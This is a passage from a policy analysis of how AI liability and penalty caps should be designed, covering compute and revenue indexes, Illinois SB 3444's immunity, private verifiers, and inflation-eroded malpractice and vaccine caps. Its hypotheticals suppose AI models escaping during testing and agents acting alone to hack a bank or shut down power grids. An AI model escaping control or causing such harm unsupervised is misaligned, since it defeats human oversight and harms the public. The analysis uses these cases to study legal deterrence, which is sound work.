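Developers could also manipulate the definition of training. They run many experiments before they train the final model, and some of their spending goes on failed runs or on generating training data. The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed counted only the "final training run" toward a model's computing cost. If a developer spent $1.2 billion on experiments and $600 million on the final run, this definition would miss two thirds of the total, and it would give a developer near the threshold a reason to do more of the work in earlier runs. By the time the bill passed, its penalties were fixed sums, so the definition affected only which companies and models it covered. SB 53 and the amended RAISE Act close one loophole by counting later fine-tuning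 and reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards, toward their 10²⁶ threshold, but neither law uses the total to set a penalty.

Training compute also doesn't reflect what happens after release. A model that thousands of companies run continuously as an agent can do more damage than an identical model used by a hundred researchers, and many models perform better with more computing time per problem. The act that New York's legislature passed required developers to test whether running a model with more computing power would increase the risk of critical harm, but no version of the act counted the computing power used to run a model when setting the penalty.

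A penalty cap based on training cost also counts computing used for safety training the same as any other computing. If a developer spent an extra $50 million on computing to train its model to refuse dangerous requests, SB 1047 would raise its maximum penalty by $5 million. The effect is small, but it penalises spending on safety.

Computing cost is a better guide to whether a company can pay a small penalty than to whether it can pay a large debt. A company that has just spent $600 million on a training run can probably pay a $60 million penalty. But the $600 million is gone, and the figure doesn't show whether the company has another $10 billion. The number of operations is also harder to check than revenue, because auditors already review company accounts. The first version of the RAISE Act let each developer assess its own computing cost, though it prohibited false statements and required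 an annual independent audit. The legislature dropped the audit requirement before passing the bill.

### How well revenue tracks danger and ability to pay

Revenue roughly indicates how many people use a model, so it reflects some of the danger that training compute misses. But revenue can be zero when the danger is greatest. A laboratory that has raised $5 billion and sells nothing would owe no penalty if the penalty were purely a percentage of revenue, even if a model escaped during testing. A developer that gives away its model's weights may earn almost nothing from a model that millions of people use.

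Revenue can also change much faster than risk. If a developer's revenue grows from $6 billion in 2025 to $60 billion in 2026, a penalty limit of 3 percent of revenue rises from $180 million to $1.8 billion. Its models have probably become more capable, but not necessarily ten times as dangerous.

With growth this fast, the same developer could face either limit for a violation in December 2026, depending on which year's revenue counts. Article 101 refers to "the preceding financial year" without specifying what that year precedes. In competition cases, EU law generally uses the last full year before the Commission's decision. That rule would give the larger limit if the Commission decided in 2027. But if customers left after a catastrophe and the Commission took three years to decide, the same rule could base the limit on much lower revenue.

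California and New York use revenue from the preceding calendar year to decide whether a developer counts as large. A developer whose revenue grew from $400 million in 2026 to $6 billion in 2027 would not count as large until January 2028, and could not face SB 53's civil penalty before then.

High revenue does not prove that a company can pay a fine. A developer that takes in $60 billion a year may spend more than that on computing and staff, so it would have to pay a $1.8 billion fine from cash reserves, new investment or borrowing. Profit would better measure some companies' ability to pay, but if fines were based on profit, a loss-making developer would owe nothing, and companies could reduce their reported profit by spending more.

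Accounting rules leave some choice over revenue as well. If a cloud company sells $100 of access to a model and passes $20 to the developer, the developer's revenue could be $100 or $20 depending on the method. Suppose a developer's yearly revenue is $50 billion counting only its share of such sales, and $70 billion counting them in full. A 3 percent limit would be $1.5 billion by the first method and $2.1 billion by the second. A statute could require every developer to use the same method. Without that rule, two companies with the same sales to users could face different limits.

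A revenue-based penalty limit also depends on how much of a conglomerate's revenue is counted. Suppose a company earns $400 billion a year, of which $10 billion comes from AI. A 3 percent limit would be $12 billion if based on total revenue but $300 million if based on AI revenue. An independent developer with $10 billion in AI revenue would face only the $300 million limit. Counting the whole group's revenue fits the group's ability to pay but not the danger of its models. If the rest of the group were excluded, companies would have a reason to put their AI in subsidiaries with little revenue.

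SB 53 and the amended RAISE Act count revenue from affiliates, meaning companies under common control, only when deciding whether a developer is large. SB 1047 required courts to hold related companies jointly liable if they had deliberately and unreasonably arranged their structure to avoid liability and this would prevent the state from collecting. The first version of the RAISE Act had the same rule, but the legislature removed it before passing the bill.

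Spending on AI research is another possible index. Dean Ball, a technology policy writer, defines it in a draft statute to include data, staff and contractors but exclude some general overheads. This index would count spending on failed experiments and work for a laboratory with no customers. But companies would have to decide which spending was "predominantly attributable" to frontier AI, and a conglomerate could probably classify some of its frontier AI spending as something else. The index would also need to exclude safety research, or developers that did more of it would face higher limits.

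### Small developers and very large ones

The choice between a fixed sum and a percentage matters most for developers with very low or very high revenue. The table applies the EU's figures of 3 percent and €15 million to three developers.

| Rule for the maximum fine | €20 million in revenue | €500 million in revenue | €60 billion in revenue |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fixed sum of €15 million | €15 million | €15 million | €15 million |
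| 3 percent of revenue | €600,000 | €15 million | €1.8 billion |
| Whichever is higher | €15 million | €15 million | €1.8 billion |

A fixed penalty equal to nine months of the smallest developer's revenue could ruin that company, while the largest developer earns the same amount in about two hours. A percentage of revenue takes the same share from each. The EU's rule acts as a fixed sum for developers with annual revenue below €500 million and as a percentage above that, so a developer with no sales can still be fined. The rule is harsh on small companies, but it sets only a maximum, and the Commission must keep each fine proportionate.

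California's penalties are much lower for both developers. Under SB 53, the developer with €20 million in revenue faces no civil penalty because it is below the $500 million threshold, and the largest developer faces up to $1 million per violation.

### Using an index to cap damages

All these percentages limit penalties paid to the state. The EU's rules on fines and the versions of SB 1047, SB 53 and the RAISE Act described here do not tie compensatory damages to revenue or compute. The ARCH Act has no damages cap that could be tied to either, and Trout's suggested $200 billion is a fixed amount.

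A legislature that wanted an indexed damages cap could not simply reuse these penalties' percentages. In the $100 billion disaster example, a cap of 10 percent of the training run's computing cost would limit victims' compensation to $60 million, or 0.06 percent of their losses. A cap of 3 percent of the developer's $60 billion yearly revenue would limit it to $1.8 billion. The developer would buy the $30 million safety measure only if it faced at least $60 billion in liability, so the cap would have to be 100 times the computing cost or a full year's revenue.

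The choice between revenue and training compute would matter most for a developer with large reserves and few sales. Suppose such a company has $40 billion from investors and $2 billion in annual revenue, and its model, which cost $600 million in computing to train, causes a $100 billion loss. A cap equal to one year's revenue would give victims $2 billion and protect the company's other $38 billion. A cap of 100 times the computing cost would be $60 billion, more than the company has, so victims could claim everything it owned. If the company had distilled the same model for $20 million, the compute-based cap would also fall to $2 billion.

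## Illinois SB 3444: no liability unless the developer was reckless

SB 3444, an Illinois bill of 2026, would have freed frontier developers from liability for certain catastrophes they did not cause intentionally or recklessly. In exchange, developers would have had to publish a safety protocol and a report on each new model. The bill would in effect have capped damages at zero, with the cap lifted for intentional or reckless conduct. Under the Oil Pollution Act, by contrast, a tanker owner that keeps its cap still owes a limited sum.

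The bill, titled the Artificial Intelligence Safety Act, stalled in May 2026. It is easy to confuse with SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, which Illinois enacted in July.

### The catastrophes it covered

Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act*, a "critical harm" meant the death or serious injury of at least 100 people, or at least $1 billion of damage to property rights. A frontier model must have caused or materially enabled the harm in one of two ways:

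- through the creation or use of a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- by acting without meaningful human intervention in a way that would be a crime if a person did it

Ordinary law would still have applied below these thresholds, so a developer could have been better off if its model did more damage. Suppose an unsupervised AI agent breaks into a bank's systems and does $900 million of damage. Victims who proved that the developer was negligent could collect the full amount. If the damage came to $1.1 billion, they would have to prove recklessness to collect anything from a developer that had met the bill's conditions. A developer facing a claim just below the threshold might therefore argue that the damage was above it.

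The bill also treated a cyberattack directed by criminals differently from one a model carried out by itself. If a gang directed a model through each step of a $5 billion attack, the developer would have had no special protection, because the attack would have involved human intervention. The developer could have been immune if the model acted alone, even though there might be no human attacker to sue. Victims could still have sued a careless deployer, because the bill protected only developers.

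### What developers had to publish

The safety protocol had to summarise how the developer tested for critical harms, what results would cause concern, what it did to reduce the danger and how it protected unreleased models from theft. The bill set no minimum standard for any of this. The protocol had to state "whether and how" the developer would use outside assessors, so a developer that used none could comply by saying so. The second document, a transparency report, had to summarise the test results when the model came out. Developers could redact trade secrets from both documents.

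A developer also had to follow its protocol, but only "prior to the release" of the model. If it promised to monitor customers for signs of an attack and stopped a month after release, it would apparently have kept its immunity. If a model escaped during testing, its developer would probably have had no protection, because it usually would not yet have published a transparency report for that model.

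There were several ways around these requirements. A developer could skip both documents if it foresaw no material difference between the new model and one it had already evaluated. A developer with a similar protocol could also qualify by agreeing to follow the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models, or by letting a federal agency evaluate its models and publish information about the released ones. (Read literally, the bill treated such a developer as meeting every condition for immunity, including the one about recklessness. The drafters probably meant only the publishing requirements.)

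Developers could also have qualified for immunity by complying with another state's "substantially similar" framework. California's SB 53 already requires large developers to publish a safety framework and transparency reports. Illinois might therefore have given those companies immunity for publishing documents that California already required.

### A careless developer and a $100 billion loss

Suppose a developer commits in its protocol to testing each model's ability to attack power grids before releasing it. Its staff run the test on a six-week-old version and don't notice that later training has made the model much better at hacking. After release, an agent running on the model shuts down several grids by itself and causes $100 billion in damage.

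Victims would probably argue first that the developer had not followed its protocol. If the protocol required testing the final version, they should win that point, and the developer would lose its immunity. If it required only testing "before release", the developer complied, though badly. The bill required only a high-level summary, so developers could have protected themselves by making vague commitments.

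A developer that lost the immunity would be liable only if victims showed that the model caused their losses and either proved negligence or persuaded a court that strict liability applied.

| What the court finds | Victims receive from a developer with over $100 billion | Victims receive from a developer with $20 billion |
| --- | --- | --- |
| It followed its protocol and was careless, but not reckless | Nothing | Nothing |
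| It broke its protocol and was negligent | $100 billion | $20 billion |
| It broke its protocol but was not negligent | Nothing, unless strict liability applies | Nothing, unless strict liability applies |
| It was reckless | $100 billion | $20 billion |

The bill did not define recklessness. Illinois's criminal code defines it as consciously disregarding a substantial and unjustifiable risk, when doing so is a gross departure from the care a reasonable person would take. If a court used that definition, victims would have to show that someone at the company knew the old test could miss a serious danger and released the model anyway. The best evidence would be an engineer's written warning that a manager had read and rejected. If nobody noticed the mistake, the developer would probably keep its immunity, however bad the mistake was. An extreme departure from reasonable care was enough for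 gross negligence in the Deepwater Horizon case, but it might not have been enough to show recklessness under SB 3444.

The recklessness standard also gives a developer a reason to avoid thorough testing, because the warnings it produces could later prove recklessness and a shallow test that finds nothing helps the defence.

With the cap C set to zero, the earlier formula for a cap with exceptions gives an expected cost of π · L, where π is the chance that a court finds the developer reckless. Suppose a fully solvent developer is deciding whether to buy the $30 million safety measure that halves a 1 in 1,000 yearly risk of a $100 billion loss. Its chance of being found reckless would be 2 percent if it bought the measure and 20 percent if it didn't.

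- With the measure, it spends $30 million and expects to pay $1 million in damages, a total of $31 million a year.
- Without the measure, it expects to pay $20 million a year in damages.

The developer therefore skips the measure. It would buy the measure only if skipping it carried at least a 31 percent chance of a recklessness finding. Skipping a precaution that every competitor already takes might carry that much risk, but skipping a new one that only a few researchers believe in almost certainly would not.

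### OpenAI's support and the bill's fate

*Illinois Senate subcommittee holds hearing on legislation to regulate AI* (Cutinello, 2026) describes the bill as an initiative of OpenAI. Its sponsor, Senator Bill Cunningham, presented it at an April hearing. The company's support soon made national news, including in *OpenAI is backing a state bill to shield AI companies from lawsuits* (Tolomia, 2026). An OpenAI spokesperson said the bill's approach would reduce the risk of serious harm while letting people and businesses have the technology.

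Anthropic opposed the bill, which one of its lobbyists called a "get-out-of-jail-free card". Anat Lior, a law professor at Drexel University, objects in Munis (2026) that the law on highly dangerous activities usually ignores the defendant's state of mind, and expects intent to be very hard to prove when AI is involved. Weil told the same reporter that developers would get near-total protection for meeting a very weak requirement.

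By mid-May OpenAI had changed its position. In written testimony quoted in Transformer's *Is OpenAI changing its tune on AI laws?*, Caitlin Niedermeyer of OpenAI said the company did not support the bill's liability protection. She wrote that OpenAI had testified for SB 3444 because the bill would help align state rules with emerging national standards, and that some people had mistaken the company's silence on liability for an endorsement.

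That explanation is hard to accept, because the bill did little besides limit liability. Publishing the protocol and the report was only a condition of the immunity, so a developer that didn't want the immunity could have skipped both without penalty.

The Senate repeatedly extended the committee deadline, then sent the bill back to its Assignments Committee on 22 May, according to the Illinois General Assembly's *SB3444* (2026). By then both companies were supporting SB 315, which they had taken part in negotiating. Moore (2026) reports in *Behind the scenes of Illinois' AI regulatory negotiations* that both had hired lobbyists in the state capital.

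Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 on 6 July. Dougherty (2026) explains in *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks* that it follows the California and New York laws and applies to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026) write in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law, Becoming First State to Mandate Independent Third-Party* that it goes further than either law by requiring a yearly independent audit. The audits begin in 2028, and only the attorney general can enforce the law, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini. Victims can't sue for a breach of SB 315, but this does not by itself remove their claims under ordinary law, as immunity would.

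### Other ways to trade protection for conduct

Other proposals would protect developers in return for different conduct. The U.S. Congress' *Responsible Innovation and Safe Expertise Act of 2025* (2025), or RISE Act, which Senator Cynthia Lummis of Wyoming introduced, rewards disclosure. The Ohio General Assembly's *H. B. No. 628* rewards verification by a state-licensed private body. In *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, Ball (2025) proposes a system in which several licensed bodies would compete to certify developers. California's SB 813, a 2025 bill, took a similar approach.

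| Proposal | What the developer must do | Its protection | What defeats the protection |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| RISE Act | Publish technical details, the model's governing instructions and its known failures, and update them within 30 days | Immunity from civil suits when professionals use the model | Recklessness, fraud, knowing misrepresentation or a missed deadline |
| Ohio HB 628 | Get the model verified | A presumption that it is not liable for injury or property damage | Evidence that rebuts the presumption |
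| Ball's proposal | Meet a private body's standards and pass yearly audits | Immunity from tort claims over misuse by others | Recklessness, deceit, gross negligence, loss of certification, or the private body's loss of its licence |
| SB 813, as introduced | Get the model certified | A defence to injury and property damage claims | Lack of a valid certificate when the injury happened |

The RISE Act leaves doctors, lawyers, engineers and other professionals liable for how they use AI. Senator Cynthia Lummis' office denies that the act creates blanket immunity (*Lummis Introduces AI Legislation to Foster Development & Strengthen Professional Responsibility*, 2025). A patient harmed by bad advice could still sue the doctor, who is usually insured. Professional liability works less well for a disaster. If an engineer relied on a model's faulty calculations and a dam failed, causing $2 billion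 of damage, the engineer's insurer might pay a few million dollars and the developer might pay nothing.

VentureBeat (2025) reports that Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project, whose team advised on the bill, tentatively endorsed it but saw three weaknesses: a company could accept liability and keep its instructions secret, 30 days could be too long in a crisis, and companies might redact too much. The first is less of a problem for victims, who would keep their claims. The bill had made no progress after its introduction, according to AIP's *Responsible Innovation and Safe Expertise (RISE) Act of 2025* (2025).

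Ohio's presumption would protect both developers and deployers, and the Ohio Legislative Service Commission notes that verification would be voluntary. Victims already have to prove carelessness in a negligence case, so the presumption would change little if the same proof could rebut it. It would matter much more if it also applied to strict liability claims. The bill had two hearings in March 2026 and was still in a House committee in May, according to the Ohio House of Representatives' *House Bill 628*.

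Ball's immunity would cover misuse by others, but not a developer whose own model escaped during testing. Ball sees AI as a basic technology like electricity or the telephone, and nobody can sue a telephone company because a customer used its lines for fraud. Ball also worries that juries with no expertise would write the first safety standards, and that one bad ruling could delay the American industry for months. The telephone comparison is weaker for frontier models, because a developer has much more control over how its model is used than a telephone company has over what callers say. The developer can train its model to refuse dangerous requests and can watch for misuse on its own servers.

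### Would developers choose lenient verifiers?

Weil objects that developers will shop for the most lenient verifier. A verifier earns money only if developers choose it, so a strict one may lose customers. Credit-rating agencies had the same incentive to be lenient before the 2008 financial crisis, when banks chose and paid the agencies that rated their mortgage bonds.

Supporters reply that the state licenses and supervises the verifiers. In Ohio the attorney general could revoke a verifier's licence, and BillTrack50 lists a lack of independence among the grounds. Ball adds a stronger penalty, under which every developer certified by a private body loses immunity if that body loses its licence. A careful company would then have a reason to avoid a lax verifier, because a competitor's accident could end its own immunity.

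This should work fairly well for common harms such as fraud, where a lax verifier's clients would soon have a worse record than others, but it works badly for catastrophes. Suppose a lax verifier and a strict one each certify five developers. Each of the lax verifier's clients has a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing a disaster in any year, and each of the strict verifier's clients has half that chance. After ten years, the lax verifier would have about a 95 percent chance of a clean record and the strict one about 97.5 percent. Supervisors could not tell them apart by their results, so they would have to judge the verifiers' tests, which takes much of the expertise that Ball wants the private bodies to supply.

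Revocation is also hard to use. Ball calls it a blunt instrument and wants the government to save it for serious misconduct. If one verifier had certified most of the industry, revoking its licence would expose all those developers to lawsuits at once, so officials might hesitate. Ball also suggests limiting how many of a verifier's staff come from the industry and requiring staff to sell their shares in AI companies. Those rules would reduce employees' conflicts of interest, but the verifier would still depend on developers for its income.

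### Can good procedures replace payment?

Rules about conduct have advantages over liability when disasters are rare. They take effect before anyone is hurt, and they can bind a company that could never pay for the harm. TEPCO and BP both faced enormous bills and still failed to take precautions, so a specific requirement might have done more than the threat of a larger payment.

But a legislature can write a good requirement only if it knows what works. Requiring double hulls was sensible because engineers understood how ships leak. Nobody has comparable knowledge about how to prevent an AI catastrophe. A developer that is immune once it follows the approved procedures has little financial reason to look for dangers those procedures miss, even though it is better placed than anyone else to find them.

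Procedures also don't compensate victims. Even if they halved the risk of a disaster, victims would bear the remaining losses, and none of these proposals creates a fund for them.

States can get better procedures without giving up liability. California, New York and Illinois now require safety frameworks without offering immunity from victims' claims in return. Immunity is easier to defend in exchange for something a state cannot readily require, but SB 3444 offered it for documents that California already required.

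Ball offers a variation that would suit catastrophic risk better, in which a legislature limits the immunity to incidents that cause less than, say, $500 million of damage. Certified developers would be protected from the more common lawsuits, where regulators can learn from experience which verifiers do good work, but would remain liable for a catastrophe. SB 3444 did the reverse, since its protection began at $1 billion.

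## Fixed dollar limits in American medicine and how inflation shrank them

In 1975 California capped part of what malpractice victims could recover at $250,000, and it did not raise the cap until 2023. In 1986 Congress wrote two $250,000 limits into the federal vaccine injury programme, and both still apply. No legislature voted to lower these limits, but inflation cut the real value of all three by about two thirds or more.

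### California's malpractice cap

California passed the Medical Injury Compensation Reform Act, or MICRA, in response to a sharp rise in doctors' insurance premiums. It capped non-economic damages, which compensate for pain, disfigurement and other losses that have no market price. Patients could still recover all their medical costs and lost earnings.

The cap reduced awards most for the most severely injured patients. Enjuris, a legal information site, describes the case of Steven Olsen, who is blind and cannot walk or eat without help. In 1995 a jury awarded him $4.5 million for economic losses and $7 million for non-economic losses. The cap reduced the $7 million to $250,000.

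The US consumer price index averaged 53.8 in 1975 and about 322 in 2025, so the $250,000 cap would have reached about $1.5 million if it had kept pace with inflation. In 2022, the last year of the old cap, $250,000 bought what $46,000 had bought in 1975.

A cap that low can make a claim not worth bringing. Suppose a careless surgeon kills a retired patient who had no earnings and few medical bills, so nearly all the damages are non-economic. According to the California Senate Judiciary Committee, the old limits on lawyers' fees began at 40 percent of the first $50,000 and fell in steps after that. A lawyer who won $250,000 could earn at most about $74,000, for a case that might take years. If no lawyer would accept the case, the surgeon would pay the family nothing.

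Doctors, hospitals and malpractice insurers defended the cap for decades, arguing that a higher one would raise premiums and drive doctors out of the state. In 1987, lobbyists for several industries and the trial lawyers wrote a truce on a napkin in a Sacramento restaurant. It let lawyers charge more in malpractice cases and left the cap alone. In 2014, trial lawyers and consumer groups put Proposition 46 on the ballot, which would have raised the cap to about $1.1 million and indexed it to inflation. Opponents heavily outspent them, and about two thirds of voters rejected it. The measure also required drug tests for doctors, so the result doesn't show how people would have voted on the cap alone.

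Supporters then qualified another measure for the November 2022 ballot, which would have adjusted the cap for inflation since 1975 and let courts exceed it in catastrophic cases. Doctors risked losing any effective limit in the most expensive cases, while the lawyers faced another costly campaign after a heavy defeat. The two sides settled before the vote. The Office of the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom Signs Legislation to Modernize California's Medical Malpractice System* (2022) lists groups from both sides as co-sponsors of the resulting law, AB 35. AMA's *California's MICRA law modernized after nearly 50 years* quotes the head of the state's medical association, who credited the two ballot campaigns with finding common ground.

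| Year | Cap if the patient survives | Cap if the patient dies |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2022 | $250,000 | $250,000 |
| 2023 | $350,000 | $500,000 |
| 2026 | $470,000 | $650,000 |
| 2033 | $750,000 | $1 million |
| From 2034 | Rises 2 percent a year | Rises 2 percent a year |

The law also lets some patients recover damages under more than one cap. ADR Services' *Written Materials for MICRA Update* (2023) explains that the law sets separate caps for three types of defendant: individual providers, institutions such as hospitals, and unaffiliated providers. A patient injured by separate mistakes at the hands of a surgeon, a hospital and a second, unconnected hospital could recover up to $1.41 million in non-economic damages in 2026. That is close to the inflation-adjusted value of the original cap, but most patients will have claims against only one or two types of defendant.

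*Civil Code section 3333.2*, as published by Public.Law, applies the cap in force on the date of the judgment or settlement, so a defendant cannot delay a case to let inflation reduce the real value of what it owes. Until 2033, each year of delay raises the cap for a surviving patient by $40,000.

The weakness of the new caps is that they will rise by only 2 percent a year. If California had raised its 1975 cap at that rate from the start, the cap would have reached only about $670,000 by 2025, less than half of what it would have been if it had kept pace with consumer prices. If inflation averages 3 percent after 2034, the new caps will lose about 18 percent of their purchasing power in 20 years.

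### The vaccine injury programme

In the mid-1980s, families were filing more than 200 lawsuits a year over the vaccine against diphtheria, tetanus and whooping cough. Two of its three American makers left the market, and the third estimated its potential liability at 200 times its annual sales. Congress responded with the National Childhood Vaccine Injury Act of 1986, which created a public fund for victims and protected the makers from most lawsuits.

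An injured person files a petition against the federal health secretary, and a court official called a special master decides it. The petitioner doesn't have to prove that the maker was careless. A government table lists known injuries for each vaccine and how soon they should appear. If an injury fits the table, the special master presumes that the vaccine caused it unless the government proves another cause. For other injuries, the petitioner must offer a plausible medical theory, a logical sequence of cause and effect, and suitable timing, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Vaccine Injury Compensation Program* (2026). The programme usually pays the petitioner's lawyer even if the petition fails.

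Victims can recover their medical costs and lost earnings without a fixed limit. Compensation for pain and suffering is capped at $250,000, and the payment for a death is a flat $250,000. If Congress had tied these 1986 amounts to consumer prices, each would have been about $730,000 in 2025.

The trust fund's money comes from a tax of 75 cents for each disease a vaccine prevents, so a dose against measles, mumps and rubella carries a tax of $2.25. *Overview and Updates of the National Vaccine Injury Compensation Program (VICP)* (Rizek, 2025) reports that the fund held $4.70 billion on 30 November 2025. In the first two months of fiscal 2026, it earned $30.5 million from investments and received $18.3 million in tax. At that pace, a year's investment income alone would nearly cover the $207 million that the fund paid to victims and lawyers in fiscal 2025. A shortage of money therefore does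 not explain why the limits have not been raised.

By August 2026 the programme had decided 26,670 petitions since 1988 and compensated almost exactly half, according to *Data & Statistics* (2026) from HRSA, the federal agency that runs the programme with the Justice Department and the court. The recent success rate is higher. In fiscal 2025 the programme received 1,300 petitions, decided 1,307 and compensated 1,049. Petitioners received 69 percent of the money paid out, compared with 42 percent for victims in the survey of ordinary tort cases, and lawyers received the rest. About 60 percent of compensated petitions end in a settlement in which the government does not accept that the vaccine caused the injury.

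The average payment fell from about $926,000 in fiscal 2000 to about $138,000 in fiscal 2025, even though inflation should have pushed it up. The frozen limit probably explains only a small part of the fall, because the mix of claims also changed. The programme began covering flu vaccine in 2005, and adults now file most petitions, many for injuries less severe than the brain damage to children in the early cases.

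Congress told the special masters to decide petitions within 240 days, but they now take two to three years on average. In 2014, government auditors found an average of five and a half years for petitions filed since 1999, after thousands of claims about autism had created a backlog.

### What the manufacturers gained

A victim who wants more than $1,000 from a manufacturer must first go through the programme. Afterwards the victim can reject its decision and sue, but the Act limits what the suit can allege.

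The Supreme Court settled the most important of those limits in *Bruesewitz v. Wyeth* (2011). Hannah Bruesewitz began having seizures as a baby after a vaccination in 1992. The programme denied her claim, and her parents sued the maker, arguing that it could have sold a safer design. The Court held, by six votes to two, that the Act bars every design-defect claim if the maker produced the vaccine properly and gave adequate warnings. Justice Antonin Scalia described the arrangement as a bargain in which makers paid for an easier system of compensation in exchange for protection from lawsuits. Justice Sonia Sotomayor objected in dissent that the ruling left nobody to make sure manufacturers kept improving their designs.

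The tax does not fill that gap. Congress at first charged different rates, including $4.56 for a dose of the combination with the whooping cough vaccine, the source of most claims, and 6 cents for a version without it. In 1997 it replaced these with the flat 75 cents. A maker that halves the injuries from its vaccine now pays the same tax as before, so the compensation scheme no longer rewards safety. Regulators, doctors and public opinion still press for safer products, and a gentler whooping cough vaccine replaced the old one in the 1990s, while the liability protection was in place.

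Some victims still try to leave the programme. A petitioner can withdraw after 240 days without a decision. Hundreds of people have sued Merck over its Gardasil vaccine, most of them after going through the programme, but in 2025 a federal appeals court ruled that only those who had filed their petitions on time could sue.

The protection also depends on which vaccines the programme covers. In January 2026 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) stopped recommending six vaccines for all children, including the flu vaccine. A court suspended the change in March, and the government appealed. The Congressional Research Service's *CDC's Updated Childhood Vaccine Schedule* (2026) explains that if the change takes effect, the health secretary might try to remove the flu vaccine from the table. People injured by it would then lose access to the fund and could sue the makers directly.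 The flu vaccine accounts for 65 percent of the decided petitions filed between 2006 and 2024, so removing it would eliminate most of the programme's current work. In October the health department also announced a research clinic and payments to doctors who report suspected side effects (Alvarado, 2026, *HHS launches new plan to strengthen vaccine injury research, reporting*).

Two members of the House tax committee, Democrat Lloyd Doggett and Republican Lloyd Smucker, introduced a bill to raise the limits in July 2026. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Vaccine Injury Compensation Modernization Act of 2025* (2026) would raise both to $600,000, require at least ten special masters rather than the current maximum of eight, and cover COVID-19 vaccines. Claims for COVID-19 vaccine injuries now go to a separate programme, which has more than 6,745 still undecided, according to the Office of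 Rep. Lloyd Doggett's *New Bipartisan Legislation to Modernize Vaccine Injury Compensation* (2026).

The bill would also raise the tax to $2.20, almost exactly what 75 cents in 1986 would be worth now. The limits on victims' compensation would rise proportionally less. The Office of Rep. Lloyd Smucker's *Rep. Smucker Introduces Legislation to Modernize Vaccine Injury Compensation* presents the $600,000 as an adjustment for inflation, but that amount matches the rise in prices only up to about 2021. The bill has no clause to adjust the limits again, so with 3 percent annual inflation, the new figure would lose about a quarter of its value in ten years.

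### Writing an adjustment clause

A legislature that wants a cap to keep its value has to choose how to measure that value. The table applies five rules to the two original figures, using official statistics up to 2025 (2024 for wages).

| Yearly adjustment | California's cap from 1975 | Vaccine limits from 1986 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | $250,000 | $250,000 |
| Fixed 2 percent | $670,000 | $540,000 |
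| Consumer prices | $1.5 million | $730,000 |
| Average wages | $2.0 million | $1.0 million |
| Prices of medical care | $3.0 million | $1.2 million |

Indexing a cap to consumer prices keeps its buying power constant, while indexing it to wages lets it rise with living standards. Wage indexing suits compensation for pain if people expect such payments to stay in proportion to what others earn. Indexing to medical prices would suit a cap on medical bills, but neither scheme caps those.

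The vaccine Act already values a disabled child's lost earnings at the average private-sector wage, minus taxes and the average cost of health insurance, so that part of an award grows with wages without a vote in Congress. The government also updates the insurance figure, most recently to $742.53 a month, according to PolicyRisk's *Government Sets New Price Tag on Vaccine Injury Insurance* (2026). Congress therefore knew in 1986 how to write an amount that adjusts over time, but it did not do so for pain or death.

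None of these measures tracks how much harm AI could do. Suppose the worst plausible loss is $100 billion and damages are capped at $15 billion, or 15 percent of it. After ten years of adjustment for 2.5 percent annual inflation, the cap would be $19 billion. If businesses meanwhile hand so much work to AI that the worst plausible loss reaches $300 billion, the cap would cover about 6 percent. An index based on the industry's total revenue would track that growth better, and one company's good or bad year would affect it less than it would affect a cap tied to that company's revenue.

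Who adjusts a cap matters more than how often it is adjusted. With 3 percent inflation, a cap adjusted every five years has lost about 14 percent of its value just before each change, far less than the 82 percent that California's cap had lost by 2022. Regulators have adjusted the nuclear premium on schedule since 1988, but the offshore oil limit did not change for 24 years even though the law required regular increases. A formula that takes effect automatically, with an official who only publishes the result, makes that kind of failure less likely.

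The clause should also specify which date's cap applies. If it is the cap on the day of the accident and victims wait ten years for payment, 3 percent annual inflation reduces its real value by about a quarter. California avoids most of this loss by using the cap in force on the date of judgment.

### Why a frozen figure survives

Suppose a higher malpractice cap would cost each of 100,000 doctors $500 a year in premiums, and patients would gain the same total. Spread over California's 39 million residents, that gain is about $1.30 a year each. The doctors would pay the extra premium every year, and they have an association that can campaign against a higher cap. The people with the most to gain cannot organise, because nobody knows which residents a surgeon will injure in ten years' time. Patients who have already been injured know what the cap costs them, but a new law usually comes too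 late to help. AB 35, for example, applied only to cases filed from 2023.

Trial lawyers partly fill the gap because they earn a share of what patients win. Their interests differ from their clients', as the 1987 truce showed.

Inflation makes the contest over caps more uneven. A cap fixed in dollars loses real value every year the legislature leaves it alone, which benefits the industry. If the cap rises automatically with inflation, the industry has to persuade legislators to vote publicly for a cut. An AI company that accepts a cap today therefore has good reason to care about the adjustment clause, and future victims have no one in the negotiations to argue for it.

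Lobbying may not be necessary. Vaccine makers pay the same tax whatever a victim receives, so a higher limit costs them little unless Congress also raises the tax. AVAC (2026), a coalition that promotes adult vaccination, supports the Doggett and Smucker bill. But amending the 1986 Act risks a fight over the makers' protection from lawsuits, which a 2025 House bill would abolish, and supporters of vaccination may have preferred to leave the whole law unchanged.

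### Did malpractice caps make hospitals less safe?

Malpractice reform offers the best direct evidence on how damage caps affect care, because states adopted caps at different times and hospitals record millions of stays. The economist Zenon Zabinski and the law professor Bernard Black studied five states that capped non-economic damages between 2003 and 2005: Florida, Georgia, Illinois, South Carolina and Texas. They measured safety using standard indicators of largely preventable harm in hospital, such as infections from a catheter in a large vein. They compared the change in each state after its cap with the change over the same years in states that had not adopted one.

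Preventable harm rose in the states with new caps, according to PSNet's summary of the published version of Zabinski and Black's study, *The deterrent effect of tort law* (2022), though Relias Media reports that deaths did not. The increase included many kinds of injury, some of which rarely lead to lawsuits. Zabinski and Black took this as a sign that liability encourages care in general, not only the specific precautions that lawyers ask about.

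The comparison has weaknesses. The five states adopted their caps within three years of each other, during a surge in malpractice premiums, so something else in those states may have changed at the same time. The indicators come from hospital billing records, which depend on how staff code a complication. And the caps did not apply to medical costs or lost earnings, so the study tested only a partial cut in liability.

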